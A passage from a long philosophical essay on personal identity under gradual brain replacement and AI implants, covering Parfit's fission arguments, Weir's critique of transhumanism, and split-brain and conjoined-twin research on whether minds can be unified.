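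Weber explains the difference by what metaphysicians call immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier state causes its later state. His example is an object with 100 parts, where a new part takes three units of time to become established. If mechanics replace r parts per unit of time, then once the work is under way 3r parts are always new, and established parts supply 100 − 3r percent of the causes of the object's next state. That is 97 percent when r is 1, 85 percent when r is 5, 70 percent when r is 10, and zero if the mechanics replace every part at once. On this account, a brain replaced slowly remains the same brain as it changes from tissue to silicon, while instant replacement and scan-and-copy destroy the brain and create another.

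The argument then depends on how long a chip takes to become an established part of a brain, which Weber doesn't specify. If a few exchanges of signals are enough, surgery lasting minutes might count as gradual, but if it takes years, Dave's hundred months might be too fast. Saying that the chips join Dave's brain is also somewhat circular, since a pessimist doubts that his brain is still there to be joined. Finally, the distinction matters only if survival requires the same continuing brain. Someone who thinks any reliable causal process can preserve a mind will point out that a scan is such a process. Weber shows that a person can accept the slow procedure and refuse the scanner without contradiction, provided they also accept borderline cases of survival or a sharp limit that nobody can locate. He doesn't claim to have proved that people would survive the slow procedure.

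### Faxes, books and paintings

Jonah Goldwater rejects the idea that the slow and instant procedures belong on one scale. In *Uploads, Faxes, and You* (2021), he recalls being puzzled as a child that a sheet of paper could go down a telephone line and still be in his father's fax machine. The machine had sent only information, which another machine printed on a different sheet. Uploading also sends information, so Ana can be uploaded only if she is the information in her brain and not the brain that stores it.

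That would make her an abstract object, like a novel, which survives as long as any copy does. A painting is a concrete object, so even a perfect copy of it is not the original. If Ana is like a novel, there could be many instances of her, all equally Ana. Goldwater argues that the leading theories of personal identity, including those based on memory, are incompatible with this view because they treat persons as concrete objects. Wiley and Koene, however, are close to accepting it, since they compare brains to printed copies of a book and personal identity to the text. Their dispute with Weber about speed therefore rests on a disagreement about what sort of thing a person is.

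One problem with the abstract view is that abstract objects don't seem to do anything. Goldwater answers that an author can revise a novel, and that a body could act for an abstract person, as Descartes's followers say it does for a soul. He doesn't claim that these answers show that the view is true.

His argument doesn't rule out Dave surviving the hundred months of replacement. Replacing neurons inside a head doesn't transmit a mind, just as replacing the fibres in a sheet of paper one by one doesn't fax it. Dave might well survive as a cyborg with one body, but this would give no reason to think he could also survive as data. Goldwater limits the point to replacement within the boundaries of the original object, which makes it hard to classify Chalmers's radio version, in which an outside computer gradually takes over the work of the neurons. The computer could be a new part of Dave's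 brain or a copy growing somewhere else. Ana would face the same uncertainty if her implant relied on a distant data centre.

### When the organism ends

On the standard biological view, Dave can survive the hundred months because the rest of his body goes on living. But if the surgeons go on to replace his heart, his liver and finally his skin, nothing is left alive. The organism no longer exists, and so neither does Dave, even though a machine remembers his childhood and answers to his name. Yet there may be no single operation that killed him. Defenders of the biological view, too, therefore have to accept either borderline cases of survival or a sharp limit on how much can be replaced.

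Others who hold a biological view think that an organism lasts as long as its brain does, because the brain sustains the capacities typical of that kind of organism. They could agree with Weber and count the silicon brain as the original brain with new parts. But if they think a brain must consist of living tissue, they would have to conclude that Dave stops existing long before the surgeons reach his heart.

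### Replacing brain tissue with living tissue

The US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) runs the closest real programme to gradual replacement, which would replace brain tissue with new brain tissue. Its call for proposals, *Functional Repair of Neocortical Tissue (FRONT)* (2025), aims to restore functions lost to strokes, injuries and neurodegenerative disease. It asks for grafts that imitate early human neocortex and mature after surgery. The neocortex is the large outer part of the brain, which handles perception, movement and complex thought. A graft might start as a disc a millimetre across and grow to a cubic centimetre. ARPA-H excludes embryonic and fetal tissue, and any project with a purpose other than restoring natural function, including enhancement.

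According to ARPA-H's *FRONT program selects performer team*, Sophrosyne Biosciences leads the chosen team, which will use only stem cells made from adult cells and will work in three phases over five years. ARPA-H's *Beyond Supportive Therapy* explains that the work will start with stroke damage to the motor cortex. The programme is meant to end with a product ready for human trials, so it may not produce any evidence from patients. In animals, earlier grafts formed connections with the surrounding brain, but ARPA-H said in 2025 that nobody had shown that a graft's circuits carried information useful to the animal.

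FRONT's manager, the neuroscientist Jean Hébert, has separately proposed replacing the whole brain in stages to defeat ageing. Hébert (2023), in *Progressive brain tissue replacement and engineering replacement tissue to reverse damage*, describes the steps for the neocortex. Surgeons first add young tissue in the space left as the brain shrinks with age. They then use light to silence a small patch of old neurons and slowly widen the patch. Hébert expects other areas to take over the patch's functions as long as the person keeps using them. The surgeons then remove the silent tissue, replace it with a new graft and begin again elsewhere. He estimates that six to ten operations over about 20 years could replace the entire brain, or roughly 10 to 17 percent each time.

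Hébert's evidence that the person would survive gradual replacement comes from people with benign, slow-growing brain tumours. In the cases he describes, a tumour gradually destroyed an area that handled language, and surgeons later removed the tumour, leaving a large hole. The patients never lost the ability to speak, and researchers found that another part of the neocortex was handling their speech. He infers that brain tissue can be replaced without interrupting the self.

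The inference goes well beyond the tumour cases, which Hébert summarised in a talk without giving data. The skill that moved in those cases was one that people practise every day. A memory of one afternoon in childhood may get no such practice, and Hébert doesn't show that it would move before surgeons removed the tissue. The tumour patients also kept most of their original neocortex, whereas patients who had his procedure would eventually have none, so their memories would have to pass from old tissue into grafts and perhaps from one graft to another.

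Unlike Dave's chips, which each take over exactly what a neuron was doing, a living graft arrives untrained and has to learn its role from the rest of the brain. If people kept their memories and character through a series of such grafts, that would be evidence that psychological continuity can outlast the tissue that once supported it. Most defenders of the biological view could agree that these patients had survived, because they would still be living organisms with living brains. But it would remain as uncertain as before whether silicon chips could do the same work or support any experience, because chips lack the metabolism and chemistry that grafted neurons share with the neurons they replace.

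## Whether being the same person is what matters

The arguments about Dave's hundred months assume that it matters a great deal whether the patient at the end is Dave, but Derek Parfit thought it matters very little. In *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) argued against the common beliefs that "Will it be me?" must have a true answer in every possible case, and that nobody can decide what to hope for or fear without answering it. If he was right, Ana could know everything worth knowing about her future without knowing whether the later person would be her.

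### One brain, two patients

His main example, which he took from the philosopher David Wiggins, is fission. Surgeons divide Ana's brain and put each half into a new body. Both people who wake up have her character and seem to remember her life. The halves are exactly alike, so neither person has a better claim to be Ana.

Most people think Ana would survive a transplant of her whole brain, and real patients have lived on after losing half of theirs. So she ought to survive if surgeons transplanted one half and destroyed the other, and it is hard to see how a second successful transplant could kill her. If she has survived, nothing could make her one of the two patients rather than the other. She might be both, a single person with two bodies and a divided mind, which Parfit didn't find absurd. But the patients could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other when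 they met, and by then it would be very odd to deny that they were different people.

His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. If only one half of the brain had reached a new body, Ana's relation to that patient would have contained everything that matters in survival.
2. After the double transplant, she has the same relation to each of two patients.
3. She can't be identical to both, and she isn't identical to just one.
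4. So what matters in survival is some relation other than identity.

The second patient would cause trouble, since two people would have one job and one family between them, but Parfit argues that this doesn't make fission a form of death. He compares anyone who thinks it does to a person who hears of a drug that would double her years of life and thinks that taking it would kill her. In fission the extra years run at the same time, which is an interesting difference, but there are still years to live.

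Parfit thought what matters is psychological continuity and connectedness, which hold between Ana and both patients. He defined these relations so that they don't presuppose identity. Someone quasi-remembers an experience if they seem to remember it, somebody did have it, and the apparent memory depends on the experience in the way memories do. Both patients can quasi-remember Ana's childhood without either being Ana.

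In later work he allowed the links to have any cause. He pointed out that people might argue over whether someone with artificial eyes really sees, but what the eyes provide would be just as good as seeing. By the same reasoning, an artificial part that maintained Ana's links to her past would give her what she wants from survival, even if the correct theory of identity implied that she was no longer the same person. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the artificial eye only has to send signals to a brain that is already conscious, whereas Ana's replacement parts might have to support consciousness themselves.

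### Twenty enhancements

Suppose Ana has twenty enhancements, and each preserves 90 percent of her direct psychological links, which include memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits. Ignoring ordinary forgetting, the share of her original links that remains after n enhancements is 0.9 to the power n, which is 53 percent after six, 48 percent after seven and about 12 percent after twenty.

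Parfit suggested counting a chain of psychological connections as unbroken if at least half the usual number of direct connections hold from each day to the next. Each of Ana's enhancements easily passes this test, so she is still psychologically continuous with the woman at stage twenty. The psychological view implies that they are the same person, as long as nobody has made a second Ana. But Parfit thought connectedness mattered more than continuity, and only an eighth of the connectedness remains at stage twenty. On his view, Ana has less reason for special concern about that woman than about the woman who will wake up tomorrow.

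The 12 percent figure assumes that each enhancement is as likely to remove an old link as a new one. If every operation rewrote the same tenth of Ana's mind, 90 percent of the original links would survive all twenty. If each operation removed a different tenth of the original links, none would remain after ten. Some links also matter more than others, and Ana would presumably rather forget a hundred phone numbers than stop loving her sister.

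Parfit imagined beings with everlasting bodies whose memories and characters slowly change in this way. They have some reason to call themselves immortal, because the chain goes on forever. But if "I" covered the whole chain, a speaker who said "I once lived by the sea" wouldn't imply that she remembered it or was anything like the person who lived there. Parfit suggested that they speak of "an earlier self" instead. In another of his examples, a young Russian nobleman similarly disowns the older man he will become, who may abandon his ideals. The speaker would decide where one self ends and the next begins.

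### Pain at stage twenty

Bernard Williams's essay *The Self and the Future* (1970) raises a difficulty for this view. In Parfit's retelling, a surgeon tells a prisoner that he is about to suffer terrible pain. During the pain, the surgeon will erase the prisoner's memories, give him apparent memories of Napoleon's life, and then give him Napoleon's character. None of this seems to give the prisoner reason to expect the pain to stop, or to fear it less. But if concern should shrink in proportion to connectedness, Ana should fear agony after stage twenty about an eighth as much as the same agony tomorrow, and hardly anyone would fear it so much less.

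Williams concluded that a person whose brain goes on supporting consciousness can have reason to fear future pain, whatever happens to their memories and character first. The example is less decisive than it feels, because Williams also showed that when a writer describes similar events as two people exchanging bodies, readers tend to think each person goes with their memories. Parfit suspected that because people's concern for themselves is simple and applies to every case they can imagine, they assume their identity must be equally simple. Still, Williams may have shown that different kinds of concern depend on different relations. Ana's hopes for her unfinished projects could reasonably fade as her links to them fade, while her fear of pain might not.

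### Garbo and the missing line

Parfit replied to Williams with several series of imaginary operations, ending with one he called the Combined Spectrum. In the mildest operation, surgeons replace a few of a man's cells with slightly different ones. He loses a few memories, gains a few that fit Greta Garbo's life, and finds he enjoys acting. Each further operation replaces more cells and makes him more like her. In the last, the surgeons destroy his brain and body and use new matter to build a replica of Garbo at thirty.

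An optimist can say that Dave survives all hundred months, but nobody can say that the man in the Combined Spectrum survives to the end, because the replica of Garbo is plainly someone else. There may be a sharp line somewhere in the series, where replacing a few more cells makes the difference between life and death. No experiment could find it, because the patients' beliefs about who they were would prove nothing. Parfit preferred the other possibility, that "Will it be me?" has no answer in the middle of the series. People could agree to draw a line, but he thought an arbitrary line couldn't make one operation as good as survival and the next as bad as death.

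Ana's enhancements resemble this series more than Dave's exact replacements do, since her brain and her character change together. Someone who believes in indivisible souls can accept the sharp line, and Parfit replies that the evidence suggests the brain carries mental life, and brains change by degrees. But the Combined Spectrum gives weaker support than fission does to the claim that identity doesn't matter, because identity might still matter in the clear cases even if the middle cases have no answer.

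### Lewis, Johnston and Olson

David Lewis tried to combine Parfit's psychological relation with the ordinary belief that one's own survival matters. He thought of a person as a series of stages spread out in time, as a road is spread out in space. Two roads can share a stretch before they fork, and on his view two people shared Ana's body before the fission and both survived it.

Parfit replied that, on this account, a person can still be psychologically continuous with someone she isn't, because the shared stage has the right psychological relation to the later stages of both people. Suppose technicians upload Ana to two computers and later destroy one of them. One of the two people who shared her early life dies, and the other survives. The one who dies is psychologically continuous with the survivor, which satisfies a desire for continuity but not a desire to go on living. Weir (2024)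 reports in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* that Lewis conceded that in such cases a person can rationally want only that someone psychologically continuous with her will be alive.

Mark Johnston thought that someone facing fission could reasonably extend their self-concern to two people, neither of whom would be them. But he considered this a sensible response to a bizarre situation that may never arise, and saw no reason for it to change how people care about themselves and their friends in everyday life. This seems right about everyday life, but it may not help Ana much. As Weir points out, a person whose mind has been copied or extensively rebuilt is in the kind of situation that Johnston treated as an exception.

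Animalists such as Eric Olson, who defend the biological view, can accept much of what Parfit says about concern while rejecting his account of identity. If Ana's brain were transplanted, an animalist could agree that the recipient should keep Ana's promises and see her friends, but still deny that the recipient was Ana. If the twenty enhancements leave Ana's organism alive, animalism implies that the woman at the end is Ana, even with only 12 percent of the links. It leaves open how much Ana should care about that woman's plans.

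### When improvement is the threat

Susan Schneider, who proposed the chip test, argues in *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019) that people who enhance themselves might end their lives without knowing it. Her argument depends on what a person must keep to continue existing. If it is the matter of the brain, replacing that matter with chips is fatal. If it is the person's overall psychological configuration, chips may be harmless, but too many changes to that configuration would be fatal.

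Many supporters of merging with AI hold a version of the second view that Schneider calls patternism, the idea that a person is the pattern of computation in their brain. She objects that a pattern can be copied. BioDave and DigiDave, for example, both had Dave's pattern. Schneider considers also requiring that a person follow a continuous path through space and time. BioDave would then be Dave, but no one could survive by uploading.

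Ana meets this requirement, since her implants go into a head that doesn't move. The danger for her is the change in configuration, and how serious that is depends on how strictly one reads the theory. On the strictest reading, a person must keep exactly the same pattern, so even learning Spanish would end her existence. On a looser reading, each pattern only has to grow out of the one before, which Chalmers thinks is enough in a gradual overhaul, and Ana survives all twenty stages. Schneider doesn't say how many changes are too many, and if Parfit was right about the Combined Spectrum, no such number exists.

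Nicholas Agar argues that enhancements far beyond the human range weaken a person's links to the experiences and attachments that made the improvement worth wanting. His objection to radical enhancement applies whether or not the person survives. As a rough illustration using the arithmetic above, if Ana's concern shrank in exact proportion to her direct links, which is stricter than anything Parfit claimed, a benefit at stage twenty would have to be about eight times as large as one today to justify the same sacrifice.

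Parfit gave part of an answer in his discussion of fusion, in which two people's bodies grow into one while they are unconscious. Someone who likes Palladio and plans to visit Venice might fuse with someone who likes Giotto and plans to visit Padua, and the resulting person would have both tastes and both plans. Conflicting desires of equal strength would cancel out, so a Labour voter and a Conservative voter would become a floating voter. Some people would regard fusion as death, but Parfit remarked that "only the very self-satisfied" would think so merely because some of their characteristics and desires had changed. Many people welcome treatments that change them. For example, an anxious person who asks for help wants to lose a trait that connects her to her past self.

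So a broken link is a loss only if there was some reason to keep it. Parfit also thought that people could choose a partner for fusion as carefully as they choose a spouse, perhaps after a trial. Ana might try out her implant too. But his example assumes that both partners' preferences would change. An engineer could make an AI system's preferences unchangeable, so that whenever they conflicted with Ana's, only hers would change.

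### Weir's dilemma

Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human intelligence. Those who succeeded would become what they call posthumans, perhaps with no biological parts at all. Weir argues that their usual reasons for wanting this conflict with their usual reasons for thinking it possible:

1. Transhumanists want to become posthuman so that they themselves can escape death and enjoy a much better life.
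2. If Parfit is right, this kind of self-concern makes sense only if identity is a deep further fact.
3. They think they can become posthuman because a person is only a pattern, which machines could preserve.
4. If a person is only a pattern, there is no deep further fact.
5. So the usual case for becoming posthuman is incoherent.

A transhumanist could concede that there is no deep fact about personal identity but deny that self-concern depends on one. Ernest Sosa, whom Weir discusses, imagines someone who loves cubes but is indifferent to six-sided solids with square faces. If this person learns that cubes are exactly such solids, they should start valuing the solids and have no reason to stop valuing cubes. Likewise, people who learn that their survival is only a kind of continuity should start valuing the continuity. Weir replies that someone who prizes amethyst for its supposed magical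 power to prevent drunkenness can reasonably stop prizing it when she learns that it is only violet quartz.

Which comparison fits depends on why people care about surviving. If they care because they believe in something like a soul, they resemble the amethyst collector. But small children fear pain without any theory of identity, and people who stop believing in souls don't usually seem to stop caring what happens to them next week. This favours Sosa, but it shows only that the concern is hard to give up, and it could still be mistaken.

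Weir's second premise also threatens much more than transhumanism. If, without a deep further fact, Ana has no good reason to want to reach the posthuman world, she has no good reason to want to wake up tomorrow either. A transhumanist who accepts Parfit's view can therefore say that an enhanced future is worth wanting in whatever sense an ordinary future is. Weir replies that any value continuity has shrinks as the links weaken, so people who value it should prefer enhancements that change human nature as little as possible. This is a serious problem for someone who hopes to become godlike, but less serious for someone who wants a better memory. The reply also overlooks the links that people are glad to lose.

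The other option is to accept the deep fact. Self-concern then makes perfect sense, and in principle there is no limit to the changes Ana could survive, but nobody could tell which changes she had survived. In reply to Chalmers's point about everyday neuron death, Weir says that by the same reasoning he could survive having 1 percent of his brain replaced with a Lego brick, since otherwise fairly common head injuries might be killing people. Yet nobody, he says, would infer from this that he could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Silicon circuits, unlike Lego, preserve the brain's functions, but assuming that this also preserves the person assumes what Chalmers set out to prove. Weir adds that a superintelligent AI couldn't settle the matter by thinking harder, because on this view no amount of physical and psychological information determines who someone is.

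This uncertainty extends beyond implants. As Locke and Kant noticed, one soul might pass its memories to another without anyone knowing. People who believe in the deep fact trust that this doesn't happen overnight, though they can't check. Weir advises them to keep enhancements moderate. That seems sensible, but their only reason to think small changes are safer is that they resemble ordinary life.

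Transhumanists could also stop appealing to self-interest. Weir quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggests that people might be satisfied if some parts of them survived and flourished, even if the result no longer counted as the same person. Schneider notes that someone who doesn't believe in selves might still want to add superintelligence to the universe. Weir thinks few people would find this attractive, and says he would rather live on by having children and writing philosophy articles. He is probably right that it would persuade fewer people than a promise of eternal life, but that doesn't make it a bad reason.

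Ana's reason is more modest than these. Untreated, her brain disease will destroy her memories and change her character, so refusing the implants would not preserve the links she has now. If the disease would leave 5 percent of those links and twenty enhancements would leave 12 percent, anyone who thinks connectedness is what matters has a reason to recommend the enhancements, whether or not the woman who results is Ana.

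## What split and conjoined brains show about coupled minds

The arguments so far have followed Ana over time, but her implant also raises the question of how many minds there are at a single moment. While the AI system answers and suggests, she and it might make up one mind, two minds, or one mind with a very intimate tool. Nobody has direct evidence about this. The closest real cases are people whose surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of their brains, and one pair of twins whose brains have been connected since birth.

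### Three kinds of unity

A mind can be unified in at least three ways. Shared access means that information in one part of a system is available to the other parts for reasoning, speech and action. Shared experience means that a single subject has all the experiences in the system. Unified action means that the parts act together instead of working against each other. These kinds of unity don't always occur together. A good rowing crew has unified action, but its members don't share a single experience. Someone who briefly can't remember a familiar person's name can't access that information, but is still one person.

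If Ana accepts the extended mind thesis, she will mostly care about access and action, since Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind because of how it guides what he does. Someone who thinks that a mind is a subject of experience will require shared experience. If the AI system has no experiences, every experience in the combined system is Ana's, so the system meets this condition automatically, as would Ana combined with her toaster. The condition can therefore rule out a merger when there are two subjects, but it can't establish one when the machine has no experiences. A lack of experience doesn't exclude the machine either, since healthy brains also run many unconscious processes independently and in parallel, as de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) note in *Split-Brain*, a review by researchers from both sides of the debate about split brains.

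### Testing one hemisphere at a time

The corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres, links the brain's two hemispheres. Surgeons occasionally cut it to relieve severe epilepsy. In the 1960s Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga found a way to test these patients' hemispheres separately. Visual information from the left of where a person is looking goes first to the right hemisphere, which also controls the left hand. The left hemisphere does the same for the right side and, in most people, controls speech. So the experimenters asked patients to look at a central point and flashed a word or picture to one side of it.

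Split-brain patients could name a picture shown on their right. When the picture was on their left, they said they had seen nothing, yet their left hand could pick out the matching object. One patient, known as Joe, drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, but didn't know why. In another experiment, a digit appeared on Joe's left. He guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down until he said the right number. This looks like two agents passing messages, much as Ana silently questions her implant. But De Haan and colleagues point out that a single person who knew the number but couldn't find the word might behave the same way.

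The two hemispheres could even disagree about what the patient wanted. *When Two Become One* (Zohny and Savulescu, 2024) describes a boy who indicated through his right hemisphere that he wanted to be a racing driver and through his left that he wanted to be a draughtsman. If the hemispheres really had different ambitions, cutting a connection could divide a person's values. But many children with intact brains would also give both answers, so the boy's answers are weak evidence that his hemispheres had different ambitions.

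Outside the laboratory, split-brain patients seem ordinary and say they feel unchanged. After surgery, some had a hand that moved outside their conscious control, but this tended to pass. Researchers have not systematically observed the patients' daily lives in much detail, so the evidence that they are ordinary is mostly informal.

### The dispute over Pinto's patients

*Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (Pinto, Neville and colleagues, 2017) reports tests on two patients whose scans confirmed that the corpus callosum was completely cut. As expected, the patients couldn't compare something on the left with something on the right. But they could tell when a stimulus had appeared anywhere in the visual field, and they recognised its location, orientation and identity much better than chance. They did equally well whether they answered with the left hand, the right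 hand or in words, even when they were highly confident. The researchers concluded that the surgery splits perception but doesn't create two conscious perceivers.

*Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) offered other explanations. Connections deep in the brain, which the surgery spares, might carry crude information about location. Each hemisphere might also have some control over the hand on its own side. A patient called JW once saw the words "bow" and "arrow" on opposite sides and drew both with his left hand, so he seemed to have combined them. But when he saw "hot" on one side and "dog" on the other, the same hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, never a hot dog. Each hemisphere had apparently used that hand to draw its own picture.

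A hemisphere's control of the hand on its own side can't explain correct spoken answers about things on the left, though connections deep in the brain might help with answers about location. Volz and colleagues also suggest cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere produces a small signal, such as a slight movement of the eyes or face, that the other has learned to use. A patient called LB could name digits from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but he took steadily longer to name larger ones. He admitted to counting under his breath until a number "stood out". It was unclear whether the information reached his left hemisphere through tiny muscle movements or through the deep connections. Pinto and colleagues published no reaction times for their experiments with spoken answers, so readers can't check for a similar delay.

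Cross-cueing probably can't explain everything, since it conveys what a stimulus is much less easily than where it is, and Pinto's patients did better than chance on both. But the critics are right that unified action doesn't establish that there is a single perceiver. According to Discover, both patients had their surgery decades before the tests, and Pinto and colleagues accept that the hemispheres may have developed new ways to share information.

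A later experiment with another patient, DDC, suggests that some of this sharing takes effort. *Visual integration across fixation* reports that he was very poor at matching two things on opposite sides, yet felt very confident about his answers. He could combine the two sides when the task forced him to work deliberately, step by step. Ana might likewise feel that she and her implant were working as one when little was passing between them.

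### One centimetre of fibres

*Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander, Bekir and colleagues, 2025) examines a new group of patients, one of whom, BT, had kept about a centimetre of his corpus callosum. His surgeon had meant to cut all of it but stopped because an artery was becoming congested (Fernandez, *New findings in split-brain science*, 2025). The surviving fibres are in the splenium, at the back of the corpus callosum, which scientists associate mainly with vision.

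Petrova (2025) reports in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication* that the study compared six patients with 100 healthy adults. Four patients had complete cuts, one kept about 62 percent of the corpus callosum, and BT kept about 10 percent. The researchers measured how closely activity in different brain regions rose and fell together while participants lay at rest in a scanner. Activity in the two hemispheres was largely uncoordinated in the four patients with complete cuts. In the other two, the coordination looked nearly the same as in healthy people, even in networks that have little to do with vision.

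Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, gave simple bedside tests to BT and three patients with complete cuts. The table shows how many answers were correct on the touch and sight tests.

| Test | BT (1 cm left) | NR (complete cut) | TJ (complete cut) | LJ (complete cut) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate a touch using the same hand | 10/10 | 7/8 | 26/26 | 3/4 |
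| Locate a touch using the other hand | 10/10 | 3/8 | 4/30 | 0/3 |
| Name an object in the right hand | 5/5 | 5/5 | 6/6 | 4/5 |
| Name an object in the left hand | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0/1 | 1/5 |
| Count fingers held up on the right | 4/4 | 4/5 | 3/3 | not tested |
| Count fingers held up on the left | 4/4 | 2/5 | 0/3 | not tested |

TJ insisted she felt nothing in her left hand, although she could locate touches on that hand with its own thumb. When her right hand couldn't arrange coloured blocks into a square, she said something was wrong with her vision. Her left hand then copied most of the patterns quickly and accurately.

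BT differed strikingly from the others, but the numbers are small. NR got three of five names right, which counts as guessing only because it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A bigger problem is that BT had at least 70 months to adapt after surgery, while the others had 6, 26 and 34. Earlier patients who had kept only the splenium and were tested within six months did show some disconnection, so BT's results may be due to the extra time as well as the fibres he kept.

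Bekir and colleagues argue that the deep connections can't prevent symptoms on their own, because all four patients had them and only BT was free of symptoms. Simulations that the same group presented to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society (2025) support this conclusion. These findings support the classic picture of the first years after a complete cut, but they are weaker evidence about Pinto's patients, who had decades to adapt.

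Michael Miller, one of the researchers, suggests in Fernandez's article that a unified conscious experience may require only a critical connection at the back of the brain. The tests measured what information BT could access and how he acted, and the scans measured correlated brain activity. These results fit Miller's suggestion, but they would look the same if BT had two conscious subjects in his head who kept each other fully informed.

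### Counting minds

Thomas Nagel argued in 1971 that split-brain patients have no whole number of minds. The right hemisphere does too much that is intelligent and purposeful to be a mere automaton, so it is hard to say that only the left one has a mind. The patients behave so ordinarily at home that it is hard to believe they have two minds, but a single mind is hard to reconcile with the experimental results. It would also be strange if a second mind existed only during experiments. Nagel suspected that the ordinary idea of a single, countable mind might fail for everyone else too.

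Tim Bayne proposed in 2008 that a split-brain patient always has a single unified experience. On his model, only one hemisphere supports consciousness at any moment, and consciousness switches between them as attention moves. This would explain why the patient notices nothing odd. Tasks that patients perform on both sides at once are harder to explain with this model. Volz and colleagues describe patients who remembered two visual sequences, one on each side, and could match either one to a later sequence. People with intact brains couldn't remember both. Bayne can reply that one side was working unconsciously, but that would mean a good deal of skilled remembering happens without experience.

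Elizabeth Schechter accepts that a split-brain patient has two minds, each with its own experiences and intentions, but she argues that they belong to one person. Persons can think about themselves as themselves, and on her account neither mind thinks of itself as distinct from the other. When either mind thinks about "me", she argues, it is thinking about the whole human being. Both hemispheres can recognise the patient's own face in a photograph, which supports her view. If she is right, Ana and her AI system could be two minds in one person, but only if the system had thoughts of its own about being Ana. Writing "I" in Ana's letters would not be enough, because a human secretary can do that too.

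Theories of consciousness also disagree about these patients. Integrated information theory implies that a complete cut leaves two subjects, because each hemisphere is far more integrated than the two are together. Global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when a central hub broadcasts it, seems to imply the same, since each hemisphere has its own hub. Recurrent processing theory, which doesn't tie consciousness to attention or report, allows for a single subject whose experiences are poorly connected.

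De Haan and colleagues, who include Pinto, Volz, Bayne and Schechter, agree that the evidence can't yet settle whether a split-brain patient is one subject or two. They suggest asking a patient to choose freely among four options, each signaled by imagining a different thing, and using a scanner to read the choice from each hemisphere separately. If the hemispheres are two independent subjects, their choices should match only about a quarter of the time.

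### Krista and Tatiana Hogan

Krista and Tatiana Hogan are Canadian twins, born in 2006, whose heads are joined. A bridge of tissue connects their thalami, the structures deep in the brain that relay most sensory signals to the cortex. According to Zohny and Savulescu, each twin can report what the other's eyes see and point to where someone has touched the other's body. Krista reacts when Tatiana eats foods Krista dislikes. Both twins react at once when either body feels pain, and each can apparently move some of the other's limbs. The twins also say they can talk to each other inside their heads.

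The evidence for all this is thin. Philosophers have relied heavily on a magazine article that the journalist Susan Dominus published in 2011, when the twins were four. There is no table like Bekir's for them, with counted trials and the score expected from guessing. Zohny and Savulescu know of no test of the silent conversations. If a facial twitch can carry information between the hemispheres of a split brain, twins joined at the skull could presumably learn a lot from each other's movements, chewing and breathing. Such cues could hardly explain how one twin describes what only the other can see, but only controlled tests could show how often this happens.

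If the reports are accurate, the twins have shared access to some sensations, but that doesn't show that they share experiences. A signal crossing the bridge might cause two separate but identical tastes, one in Krista and one in Tatiana. Or there might be a single taste that both of them have. Tom Cochrane argued in 2020 that a single shared taste is possible, although no practical experiment could show it directly. The brain seems to process particular contents in particular places, so one patch of tissue might give a single experience to two subjects, who would overlap like two houses that share a wall. Some philosophers similarly describe a split-brain patient as two subjects who share some experiences but not others.

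Cochrane assumes that an experience depends mainly on where the brain processes its content. If the experience depends instead on how information spreads through a whole brain, the twins probably have two experiences, because they have two brains.

The story about food matters for Ana's values. If Krista does taste what Tatiana eats, and hates it while Tatiana happily keeps eating, then two people can share even a sensation and still disagree about whether it is good.

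### From two people to a person and a machine

No existing link between people comes close to the twins' bridge. In a 2019 experiment called BrainNet, two people watched a game like Tetris while electrodes on their scalps picked up their decisions about whether to rotate a block. A third player, who couldn't see the screen, received each yes-or-no decision as a magnetic pulse to the visual area of the brain and then made the move. More than forty years ago, the philosopher Paul Churchland imagined a much richer link, an implanted transducer that would let two people exchange information as fluently as the two hemispheres of a brain do.

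Zohny and Savulescu place couples on a spectrum according to how far their minds have merged. "Connected companions", at one end, are an ordinary couple who call and text each other. A "harmonized pair", in the middle, transmit some thoughts and feelings directly but remain two people with separate consciousnesses. A "singular duo", at the far end, have memories, preferences and ways of thinking that have blended into one new psychology. They list eight factors that bear on where a couple falls: how much thinking they share, how much experience they share, the bandwidth of the link, how long and stably it lasts, how much control each keeps over it, how far each depends on the other's mental contents, whether they see themselves as one, and how quickly they merged.

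They limit their discussion to two consenting people and set AI aside. If Ana's partner is an AI system with no experience, most of the eight items on their list still make sense. Engineers could measure the bandwidth, and her doctors could test how well she remembers things with the system switched off. But Ana would have no one to share experience with, and the system could not come to see itself as part of a couple. She could score highly on most of the list without her mind being joined to another.

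Ana would also bear the risks alone if the machine felt nothing. Zohny and Savulescu think that a very rapid merger could be a kind of death for the people who enter it, because the new psychology would continue theirs but keep few direct links to either. In Ana's case, only she could die in this way. They also warn that one mind might dominate what the merged pair says and does, leaving the other "locked out". An unfeeling machine could dominate Ana without enjoying the power or feeling ashamed of it.

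Decisions about separation would be easier if the AI felt nothing. When one of two merged people wants to separate, their interests may conflict, and Zohny and Savulescu see no reason why anyone should have to go on sharing experiences. If Ana wants her implant removed and the system feels nothing, only her interests count, though she may have come to depend on it. If the system does have experiences, there may be two patients to consider, and the doctors would have to find out what the second one wanted.

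### Inferences that fail for a machine

BT's recovery doesn't show that a narrow link would be enough to make Ana and an AI system one mind. If the fibres are evenly spread, a tenth of the corpus callosum is still about 20 million of them, far more than the number of electrodes on any existing implant. BT's hemispheres also developed together, had a full set of connections for 22 years, and still share a brainstem and a body. His remaining fibres may have preserved a unity that already existed, whereas Ana and the AI system would have to create one.

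If the machine's activity rose and fell in step with that of Ana's brain, that wouldn't show much either. In work presented to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society (2024), the visual areas of completely split brains seemed to be coupled when patients had their eyes open, but not when their eyes were closed. The hemispheres were probably just receiving the same light. Similarly, if an AI system watched the world through a camera on Ana's glasses, its activity could rise and fall with that of her visual cortex without any link between them.

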